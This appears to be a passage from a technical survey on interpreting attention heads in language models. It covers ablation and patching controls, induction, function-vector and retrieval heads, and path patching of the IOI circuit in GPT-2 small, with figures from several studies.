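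Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads. But heads' induction scores and function-vector scores were correlated. Few heads were in the top 2% on both, yet the top heads on one score were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. They repeated the ablation, leaving out any induction head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did a lot of harm when they left out those that were also top induction heads. If they had compared only with random heads, they would have attributed to induction heads an effect that came mostly from heads with both properties.

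A single control head is a poor baseline. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a system built on Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 63.3% of 30 attempts at a cube-moving task. Zeroing one control head in layer 26 lowered the success rate by 16.7 percentage points, and zeroing the head under study, in the same layer, lowered it by 3.2 times as much. That ratio depends heavily on which control head the researchers picked. In a sweep of the whole layer, the head under study ranked fourth of 32. This is weaker evidence that the effect is specific to that head, since one in eight heads in the layer would have done at least as much damage.

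Random controls can also reverse a conclusion. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) measured how closely a Gemma model's answers to everyday reasoning problems followed human accuracy. They zeroed heads that respond to a problem's abstract structure (abstraction heads), heads that respond to its particular content, and random heads, which they drew five times for each group size. Removing the abstraction heads reduced the match with humans less than removing random heads did. Without the random control, readers might have taken any drop after removing the abstraction heads as evidence that those heads mattered.

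Removing the content heads did more harm than removing either the abstraction heads or randomly drawn heads, and Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the content heads make the model respond like a human. But the content heads tend to lie in earlier layers than the abstraction heads, and the random heads came from all depths. Earlier heads feed more of the network, so depth could explain part of the difference. Comparing each group with random heads from the same layers would separate the effect of depth from the effect of the chosen heads.

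Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights, one of the null models that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes. Balogh did so and found no heads that singled out repeated words, so the pattern came from training, not the architecture. For ablation, however, a random network is a weak control because it cannot do the task and so has hardly any performance to lose.

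### Accuracy at its floor and ceiling

To test whether an effect is specific to one task, researchers need a measure that can detect damage on other tasks. In Huang's second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20, GPT-2 small got none of the 200 sums right, so removing heads could not lower its accuracy. Its accuracy on the copying prompts was 99.5%, which could fall, but only if the model came to rate another word as more likely than the right one.

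Log-probability can still change when accuracy is near its maximum or minimum. On the copying task it averaged −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 44% for the right word. A drop of 0.412 nats would lower that to 29%, which can still be higher than any other word's probability, so accuracy might not change. On the sums the average was −7.44 nats, or about 0.06%. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so log-probability can keep falling after accuracy has reached zero.

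### General damage

Huang measured specificity by subtracting the drop on arithmetic from the drop on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the five chosen heads, because removing one of them also caused an average drop of 0.273 nats on sums the model could not do. Random sets of heads had a mean difference of 0.011 nats, but 90% of them ranged from −0.130 to 0.163, so the chosen heads were not clearly different from random sets (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to running one larger test, with 500 prompts per task, and reporting it whatever the outcome. In that test the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), although removing the chosen heads still reduced copying far more than either control did.

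In DistilGPT2, the same procedure gave a difference of 0.492 nats for the chosen heads and 0.023 for random ones (p = 0.001). Five heads can therefore have an effect specific to copying in one model without reliable evidence of that effect in a closely related model.

The test in GPT-2 small has a bias against finding specificity. For a one-token answer, a small fall of $\delta$ in the right token's logit lowers its log-probability by

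$$\Delta\log p\approx(1-p)\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the token's probability. At 44% this is 0.56δ, and at 0.06% it is almost the whole of δ. A head that lowered the right logit equally on both tasks would therefore appear to do more harm to arithmetic. The choice of task is also awkward. A model that cannot add has no arithmetic to lose, so a drop probably reflects some more general loss, such as a weaker expectation that a number comes next. A second task that the model could do would have been more informative.

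Another reason to suspect general damage is that four of the five heads are in the first two layers. The three in layer 0 cannot be induction heads, because induction heads depend on a head in an earlier layer, as do those in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. Balogh's standard test identified 16 induction heads in GPT-2 small, all in layers 5 to 11, and only one of the five chosen heads, 11.0, is in that range.

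Head 0.10 may help directly, since it signals a repeated name in the IOI circuit and the copying task also repeats words. But every later layer takes input from the first two, so removing any of the four heads there could disturb many computations at once. The absence of layers 5 to 10 from the top five also does not show that the induction heads do nothing, because there are many of them and the others might compensate for any single one that Huang removed. Huang does not claim that the five heads carry out induction.

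Some early heads matter for almost every task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* calls them universal heads and finds them mostly in the first two layers. Zeroing one of them, head 1.29 in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on programming and 37.9 on general tasks. The model often repeated a single sentence when solving word problems, and it answered every question in one programming test with the same prime-checking function. A researcher who tested only mathematics would have mistaken head 1.29 for a mathematics head, so the study removes universal heads from its lists before reporting task-specific ones.

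A very selective attention pattern does not guarantee a specific effect. Balogh's four initial candidate heads gave 51 to 146 times as much attention to an earlier copy of the current word as to unrelated words. Balogh ablated them together and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as predictions get worse.

| Ablation | Change in perplexity, repeated words | Change in perplexity, no repeated words |
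|---|---|---|
| Mean | +9.3% | +13.0% |
| Zero | +14.3% | −0.3% |

Under zero ablation, the chosen heads appear specialised for repetition, but under mean ablation they matter slightly more for sentences without it. Balogh compared these heads with ten control sets of heads from the same layers. Under mean ablation, the difference between the two kinds of sentence was −3.7 percentage points for the chosen heads and averaged −0.5 ± 1.7 for the controls. Under zero ablation, the controls varied too much for the comparison to be useful. Balogh trusts the mean-ablation result and concludes that the chosen heads also do work unrelated to repetition.

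### Opposed groups and altered donors

General damage should push a model's behaviour in roughly the same direction, whichever heads a researcher removes. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, tested two groups of heads that should have opposite effects. They studied five models that take images and text, using questions with a false premise, such as one about a dog's collar when the picture contains no dog. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it accepted the premise.

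To find the heads, the researchers ran each model on the misleading question and replaced one head's output with the output that head produced for a neutral question about the same image. They called the head "driving" if this made the false answer less likely relative to the true one, and "resisting" if it made the false answer more likely. They selected heads on 256 examples, then zeroed them on 500 others while the model wrote its answers.

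In all five models, removing driving heads reduced hallucination and removing resisting heads increased it. Removing equal numbers of both gave a rate between the two. Removing the same number of random heads, averaged over five draws, left the rate near its original level. The increase after removing resisting heads would not be explained by general damage to the model, which might lower the rate because a nonsensical answer does not accept any premise. The opposite effects are therefore stronger evidence than the random control alone. The random heads came from all layers, while the chosen ones were mostly in the middle and later layers, so a layer-matched control would still have been useful.

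Jiang and colleagues identified the driving heads using absent objects, but the heads also affected questions with false attributes or relations. In InternVL3-8B, removing them cut the hallucination rate from 69.0% to 42.9% for objects, from 84.9% to 59.1% for attributes and from 80.3% to 62.3% for relations. On a separate benchmark, the reduction ranged from 18.7 percentage points in LLaVA-NeXT-7B to 4.2 in LLaVA-7B. The heads seem to promote false premises in general, though much more in some models than others.

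Wessel copied attention-head activations from a prompt with ten examples of a rule into a prompt with one. The rule was that the third token should repeat the first. Patching all the circuit's heads raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy from 16.5% to 87.5%, while patching the same number of heads from outside the circuit lowered it to 9.0%. In Llama 3.1-8B, however, patching random heads raised accuracy from 59.5% to 66.5%. Because patching arbitrary heads can change accuracy, researchers need to compare a circuit's result with the result from such heads as well as with the unpatched model.

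The two prompts shared words, so a successful patch might have carried the answer across instead of the rule. Wessel tested this with a shuffled-token donor, a prompt that follows the same rule with entirely different words. Patching the heads thought to carry the rule gave Llama 83.0% accuracy with either donor. Gemma reached 70.5% with the ordinary donor and 54.0% with the shuffled one, which kept about 69% of the gain. The patched heads therefore carried the rule largely independently of the words in Llama, but some of what they carried in Gemma depended on particular words.

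Wessel ran a similar control for the rule vector that had raised accuracy on prompts without examples. A random vector of equal length lowered accuracy from 11% to 0.5%, so a large change to the model's state was not enough to produce the right answers.

### Measuring off-target effects

Off-target effects are changes in behaviour that the chosen heads are not supposed to control. Researchers can look for them in other tasks, the loss on ordinary text, and the fluency of the model's writing. The table gives results from two such studies. In the first three rows, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* zeroes five heads and measures off-target effects by the average of four general benchmarks. In the last three, Jiang and colleagues zero driving heads only when a detector signals a conflict between question and image, and measure off-target effects by accuracy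 on the paired neutral questions.

| Model and heads | Intended change, percentage points | Off-target change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics heads | −60.5 (word problems) | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming heads | −34.9 (programming) | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rhyming heads | −18.3 (rhyming) | −2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, driving heads | −4.7 (hallucination) | −0.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, driving heads | −18.2 (hallucination) | −1.9 |
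| LLaVA-7B, driving heads | −18.8 (hallucination) | −6.5 |

Hallucination fell by nearly the same amount in the two LLaVA models, but one lost more than three times as much accuracy on ordinary questions as the other, so measuring only the intended change is not enough. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the detector sometimes misfires or that the driving heads are less specific to conflicts in that model. Permanently removing the heads could reduce accuracy further, since the detector is meant to leave them intact on neutral questions.

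The other tasks should share the target's format but require a different ability. In two smaller Llama models, the compressed-sensing study looked for heads behind answers to WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing a single head brought the score close to the 25% expected from guessing and left the average of three general benchmarks largely unchanged. But the same ablation also reduced the score on MMLU, which has a very similar format, to near chance, so the head may handle that kind of multiple-choice question on any subject rather than hazardous knowledge specifically.

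Loss on ordinary text covers a wider range of behaviour, but it averages over many tokens and can hide that the model has lost a narrow ability. Balogh's test on sentences without repeated words is more targeted, because it measures damage where the supposed function should not matter. Reading the model's answers can reveal a breakdown that a mathematics score records only as wrong answers. Removing head 1.29, for example, led to repeated sentences and identical functions. Jiang and colleagues also had another language model rate answer quality from 0 to 4. In InternVL3-8B, the rating fell from 2.67 to 2.47 while hallucination fell by 22 percentage points.

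The heads in a group also contribute unequally to its effect. With 100 trial ablations, the compressed-sensing method recovered on average a third of the five heads ranked highest for mathematics in a one-by-one sweep of Llama-3.1-8B. It could still choose damaging groups because two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, accounted for a 35-point drop on their own. Calling all five "mathematics heads" would overstate the role of the other three.

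### Checks for each strength of claim

Huang ranks claims about a component from weakest to strongest: a correlation, information that a researcher can decode from it, an effect of intervening on it, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. Huang places the GPT-2 small result at the third level. The table lists the minimum checks that would support common claims based on head interventions. Every claim also needs the checks in the first row.

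| Claim | Weakest sufficient checks |
|---|---|
| Altering this head changes performance on the task | a verified hook, a measure that can still move, and either a threshold corrected for the number of heads or a second set of prompts |
| These heads matter more than others | many control sets of equal size and similar depth, tested on prompts that played no part in the selection |
| The effect belongs to this type of head, not a related type | a repeat of the ablation without the heads that also score highly for the other type |
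| The effect is specific to the task | a task of similar format that the model can do, the loss on ordinary text and a sample of the model's writing, with control heads tested in the same way |
| These heads carry a particular kind of information | a donor prompt that shares only that information with the destination prompt, and patches of equally many other heads |

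## Heads with identifiable jobs

Three kinds of attention head occur in enough models to have widely used names. Induction heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, function-vector heads carry a summary of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, and retrieval heads copy facts out of long texts. Researchers find all three in much the same way, by scoring every head on a diagnostic task, selecting the highest scorers, and then ablating or patching them on other tasks.

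### How induction heads continue a sequence

Suppose a text has contained "apple stone" and the model has just reached a second "apple". Two heads in different layers can work together to predict "stone":

1. At the position of "stone", a previous-token head in an early layer attends one place back and adds a vector that identifies "apple". The residual stream at "stone" now carries information about both words.
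2. At the second "apple", an induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current word. Its keys depend on what the previous-token head has written, so the query matches the key at "stone", the position that came after the earlier "apple".
3. The induction head therefore attends to "stone". Its value matrix and output projection turn what it reads there into a vector that raises the logit of "stone".

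The same steps continue any sequence "A B … A" with B, even if A and B never occurred together in training. These steps require at least two layers, one for each head.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also describes evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2. The earlier head, acting at the second "apple", attends to the first "apple" and copies its positional embedding, the vector that marks a token's place in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Because the earlier head's output is needed at the second "apple" in this mechanism but at "stone" in the other, an ablation at a single position could miss it.

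Tracing these steps through the weights is hard in a model with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Many later researchers measure only the first property. Yin and Steinhardt repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and compute

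$$S(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{50} w_h(i)$$

where $w_h(i)$ is the attention that head $h$, at the second copy of token $i$, gives to whatever came after the first copy. They average this over 1,000 sequences and divide by the total attention, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of its prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. After early training, this difference was about −0.4 nats, which means the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

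Ablations give causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models. Olsson and colleagues ablated single heads more than 50,000 times, and in models with two to six attention layers and no MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Ablating induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but the researchers call this only suggestive evidence that the heads are the main cause, because some of the learning could come from attention layers and MLPs acting together.

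For their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues had no complete set of ablations and relied mainly on timing. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period in which in-context learning improved sharply. For the large models, they had only about 15 snapshots of training, so changes that happened at different times could easily appear simultaneous. Other mechanisms may also have formed in that period. They note that a model that has just learned to combine heads across layers could gain many abilities besides induction at once.

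They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. Each head's key became a learned mixture of the keys at the current and preceding positions:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a trained number and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The mixing does what a previous-token head would otherwise do. With this change, one-layer models showed a sudden improvement in in-context learning, which they normally don't, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence than timing alone. It shows that making induction possible is enough to produce the improvement in a small model, but it doesn't show what else contributes in a large one.

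Olsson and colleagues also gave examples of induction heads in their largest model that did more than literal copying. One attended to the corresponding word in an earlier translation of the same sentence. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words, put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. These examples make it plausible that a copying mechanism could support more abstract learning. However, they are selected cases, and the evidence for them comes from attention patterns and estimates of the heads' direct contributions to the logits, not from ablation.

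### Ablating induction heads in larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ranked the attention heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching. They then mean-ablated the top 1% and 3%, which in Llama is about 10 and 31 of 1,024 heads. For comparison, they ablated random heads with the same distribution across layers.

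In the artificial tasks, the prompt contains labelled examples and the model must label one more. In the repetition task, sequences like "X H X H" are labelled "Foo" and random sequences are labelled "Bar". In a word task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". Chance accuracy is 50%. The table gives accuracy with ten examples.

| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% |
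|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repetition, InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Words, Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Words, InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Ablating about ten heads in Llama removed most of its ability to recognise repetition, while ablating layer-matched random heads had a much smaller effect. The word task looks more robust partly because of a ceiling effect. With only five examples, ablating the same ten or so heads lowered Llama's accuracy on that task from 83.1% to 72.1%, while ablating the random heads lowered it to 82.1%.

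Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama, ablating the top 1% removed 63.8% of this gain on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews it removed 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. Hate speech detection did not show the usual difference between induction heads and random heads in Llama. This measure can be misleading because anything that raises accuracy without examples reduces the gain. Partly for this reason, ablating a random 3% in InternLM appeared to do more harm on a pronoun task than ablating induction heads.

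To test whether the heads' attention patterns mattered, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to it. In the repetition task, this prevented the colon before the missing label from attending to earlier labels, which also came after colons. Blocking these links in the top 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as far as ablating the heads. In InternLM, blocking them in the top 3% lowered it to 61.2%, well below the 72.5% after ablation. A likely explanation is that a blocked head must attend elsewhere, so it writes information from the wrong place, while a mean-ablated head writes a fixed vector.

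These experiments are good evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores help larger models learn from examples by reading earlier labels. They are weaker evidence that induction is what makes these heads useful. Crosbie and Shutova call their heads "behavioural" induction heads because they did not trace the previous-token heads that should provide their input. Another kind of head also attends to earlier answers.

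### Function-vector heads

A prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" never states that the task is to give antonyms. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry this unstated instruction to the end of the prompt. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for task $t$, to get $\bar a_h^{\,t}$. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and patched in one head's average at a time. A head's score was the resulting increase in the probability $P$ of the right answer $y$:

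$$P(y\mid \tilde p,\; a_h:=\bar a_h^{\,t})-P(y\mid \tilde p)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. The average is over prompts with different words, so it mostly preserves what the task has in common across them.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, the ten best heads over all tasks lay mainly in the early and middle layers. They attended mostly to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues added up the average outputs of these heads:

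$$v_t=\sum_{h\in A}\bar a_h^{\,t}$$

where $A$ is the set of selected heads. They called the sum a function vector and added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, at the last token of a new prompt. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English–French translation.

| Model | Heads used | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
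|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues scored only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so these figures measure how much of that ability the vector restored, not how well the model does on the tasks overall. For comparison, they added the average of the entire residual stream in GPT-J. This raised accuracy without examples to only 9.5%, so the selected heads provided a much more effective signal than the stream as a whole.

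The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced an antonym of x within five tokens 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. The researchers also considered whether a function vector merely makes one kind of word more likely, such as French words. They found that the vectors often encoded the likely output words, but that this information alone was not enough to reconstruct a working vector.

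A vector that makes the model perform a task on an unrelated prompt shows what the heads' outputs contain, whereas ablating a head shows that the model depends on it. But the vector is a sum of the outputs of ten heads, and some of them may contribute little to it. Selecting heads by patching them one at a time into a corrupted prompt can also miss heads that help only in combination, a weakness of all denoising.

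Wessel transferred a rule to a prompt that gave no hint of it. The prompt contained two arbitrary tokens, and the third could repeat either the first or the second. Wessel patched 16 of Gemma 2-2B's 208 heads with their outputs from a prompt with ten examples. When the examples repeated the first token, the share of answers that did the same rose from 1% to 56%. When they repeated the second, the share of answers repeating the second rose from 8% to 73%. Since the prompt was the same in both cases, the patched outputs must have determined the answer. Nine of the 16 heads retrieve the answer itself, and the other seven carry the rule. Patching only the nine produced the first token 18% of the time, so most of the effect depended on the seven.

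Function vectors need other components to carry out the task. When Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, their effect fell sharply, which suggests that later computation has to act on them. Wessel's ablations support this. When a vector for repeating the first token was applied, the model was 86% accurate without examples. Zeroing the nine retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 13%, a drop similar to the one described earlier for the other rule. Wessel had multiplied the vector by 25 to get the largest effect, so the model's state may have been far from normal. However, the random-vector control shows that a large change alone does not produce the right answers.

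### Comparing the two mechanisms

By 2025, researchers had proposed two kinds of heads to explain how models learn from examples in a prompt, induction heads and function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on each explanation and mean-ablated the top 1% to 20% by each score. When they excluded heads that scored highly on both, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads.

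Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap more than a comparison of the top-scoring heads suggests. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the others they shared only 5 to 15%. But the top function-vector heads also had fairly high induction scores, typically at the 93rd percentile. In a model with 1,024 heads, such as Pythia 6.9B, a head at that percentile ranks about 72nd by induction score. Ablating the top 2%, about 20 heads, would leave it in place, but ablating the top 10% would remove it. This explains why the damage from ablating induction heads approached the damage from ablating function-vector heads as Yin and Steinhardt ablated more heads.

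Yin and Steinhardt found that the choice of metric accounted for even more of the disagreement with earlier work. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much easier late tokens are to predict than early ones. Names and phrases recur in a long text, so copying can improve this measure without the model inferring any task. Yin and Steinhardt measured both this and few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads harmed the prediction of late tokens more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Ablating function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot accuracy, so the two abilities that researchers had called "in-context learning" depend on partly different heads.

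Ablating either group had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model, but the gap grew with model size. Olsson and colleagues had done their ablations on small models, and the results at that scale still conflict. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in their smallest models, ablating induction heads affected late-token prediction no more than ablating random heads, while Olsson and colleagues found clear effects in models of two to six layers. The studies used different models and ablation procedures, and neither included a test of which difference explains the conflict.

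This comparison does not clearly overturn Crosbie and Shutova's result. They did not spare function-vector heads, so heads with both properties could have caused some of the damage. But they ablated only 1% or 3% of heads, and at those levels the overlap in Yin and Steinhardt's models was small or zero. The tasks also differ. In the repetition task, the right label is always somewhere in the prompt, so a head that finds a similar example can copy its label. In many of the tasks Yin and Steinhardt took from Todd and colleagues, such as naming a country's capital, the answer usually does not appear among the examples, so copying helps little. Induction heads may matter for learning arbitrary labels even if they matter little for recognising a familiar task. Repeating the ablation in Llama-3-8B while leaving the function-vector heads intact would test this.

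Yin and Steinhardt scored heads for both induction and function-vector behavior at eight points in the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, in slightly deeper layers. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. They saw no heads change from function-vector heads to induction heads.

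Yin and Steinhardt suggest that some heads start with induction, a simpler mechanism, and later develop a better one. Function-vector heads could instead combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores could fall because their attention becomes more varied. They consider this less likely, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot. No one has directly tested either explanation, for example by suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did, so induction may well have been more important early in training than at the end.

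### Retrieval heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced a method for finding heads that copy information from a long text. It uses the needle-in-a-haystack test, which places a short statement (the needle) somewhere in a long irrelevant text and asks a question that the statement answers. While the model writes its answer, a head "retrieves" a token if its largest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle. Its retrieval score is the share of the relevant tokens that it retrieves:

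$$S_h=\frac{|G_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $G_h$ is the set of tokens the head retrieves. A head that retrieves one of four tokens scores 0.25. Averaging over many tests gives the final score.

A high score shows only that a head attends to the right word as the model writes it, so another head could be doing the copying. The causal evidence comes from masking the top retrieval heads in a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long texts, which significantly reduced its performance on the test and led it to make up answers. Masking random other heads did not affect its performance. The study found that versions of a model trained further for chat or longer texts used the same retrieval heads as the original.

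The share of heads that count as retrieval heads depends on the cut-off, which *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats as an adjustable setting. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025) counted every head with a score above zero. By this standard, Llama-3-8B had 157 retrieval heads (about 15% of its 1,024 heads) after training on questions with an answer in a single document, and 129 (about 13%) after training on questions that combine facts from three. Many of these heads scored very low. Even those that Llama used for both real and synthetic single-document questions averaged only about 0.05, and a stricter cut-off would exclude many of them.

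Zhao and colleagues confirmed that masking the top-scoring heads did more harm than masking equal numbers of random heads, averaged over three draws, in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The random heads were not matched by layer, although the heads that retrieve answers lie mainly in the last two thirds of the model. The heads involved also varied with the task, so a set of retrieval heads found on one task only partly identifies those used in another. The cosine similarity between two sets of head scores is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they have no heads in common. In Llama, it was 0.84 between the two question-answering tasks, but only 0.44 between single-document questions and a task in which the model had to cite documents by number.

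They then used patching to see whether these heads explained why models trained on synthetic long texts did worse than models trained on real ones. They ran both versions of a model on the same prompt and copied head outputs from the version trained on real data into the version trained on synthetic data. In one condition, they patched shared heads, which had a positive retrieval score in both versions. In another, they patched an equal number of heads that retrieved only in the version trained on real data. The control used random heads. The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the answer matches the right one. These are two of the results for Llama on single-document questions:

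| Synthetic training data | Unpatched | Shared retrieval heads | Other retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up values in a symbolic dictionary | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Real names in repetitive filler text | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

We would expect the dictionary result if the better version did its retrieval in the shared heads. With repetitive filler, however, patching random heads worked best. Zhao and colleagues conclude that patching the shared heads works best overall, and their data support this as a general tendency. Across 34 comparisons in the two models, the shared heads scored higher than random heads in 27 and higher than the other retrieval heads in 25. In eight comparisons, patching the shared heads left the model worse than before.

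Random heads can help partly because the researchers had trained all the attention heads and nothing else, so any head from the better version might carry some of its improvement. The control is also hard to interpret because the paper calls it random attention heads in one place and random retrieval heads in another. Masking shows that models depend on high-scoring retrieval heads, and patching shows that these heads are often a good place to intervene, but not that retrieval happens only there.

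### From a score to a job

Researchers assign each of these names based on a head's score on a diagnostic task. The scores vary continuously, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads for each of their two groups. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads had prefix-matching scores of at least 0.3, and a few reached 0.98. Heads at both levels may be called induction heads, although a head scoring 0.3 puts most of its attention elsewhere during the diagnostic task. Ablating the whole group also does not show that each head in it has the effect.

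Heads with the same name may have been selected by different methods. Wessel's retrieval heads are those whose patched outputs change which token the model gives when the rule stays the same. Gupta and colleagues adapted the needle score to the IOI task with a cut-off of 0.1, and the heads they call retrieval heads do the same job as Wang and colleagues' name movers. These groups may overlap with the heads that find a fact in a long document, but the shared name does not establish this. For function vectors, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far each one's output on a task deviates from an average-based prediction, instead of by patching. Seven to ten of the ten selected heads stayed the same when the prompts changed. The selection is therefore reliable, but it could still pick out heads for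 some reason other than their supposed job.

Saying "this head does X" can overstate a finding in several ways. It may suggest that the head does nothing else, although Olsson and colleagues found that a head which copied random tokens also attended to matching words across languages. It may suggest that no other head does X, but Crosbie and Shutova note that a targeted ablation cannot show this. It may also suggest that the head carries out a whole process when it supplies only one step. Function-vector heads signal which task to perform, for example, and an induction head depends on an earlier head to find the right position. A claim is easier to check if it states the score and cut-off used to select the heads and the behaviour tested. For example, mean-ablating the roughly ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B lowered its ten-example accuracy on three letter-pattern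 tasks by 24 to 32 percentage points. Ablating random heads in the same layers lowered it by 5 to 6 points.

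## Assembling heads into a circuit and testing it

A circuit specifies which heads matter to a behaviour and how they act on one another. A list of the heads alone doesn't explain how the model produces the behaviour, because it leaves out these connections. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They claim that its heads find the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

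### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, while path patching changes it only for chosen receivers. Besides the logits, the receivers can be the queries, keys or values of particular later heads. To measure how much head $h$ matters through the queries of head 9.9, for example, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save every head's output.
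2. Run it on the original prompt with $h$'s output from the second prompt, holding all other heads at their original outputs while the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Save the queries that head 9.9 would now compute.
3. Run it on the original prompt once more, with $h$ left alone and only the saved queries inserted. Let everything after them recompute, and record the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route from $h$ to the queries that passes through another head, so any change in step 3 must come from $h$'s own influence on those queries. For the second prompt, Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, and they averaged the results over more than 200 pairs.

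### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. At the last token, patching the direct path from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads, called name movers, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit.

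Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names in general by multiplying the residual stream at a name by a head's value matrix and output projection, then by the unembedding. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time for every name mover, but less than 20% of the time for an average head. Since the name movers copy whichever name they attend to, the researchers next looked for why these heads attend to "Mary".

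Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, called the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). These heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention from the last token on the second "John". Patching the paths from all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could influence the name movers by sending them the repeated name (a token signal) or the position where it first occurred (a position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two signals' effects by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts that altered one signal or both. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

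| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

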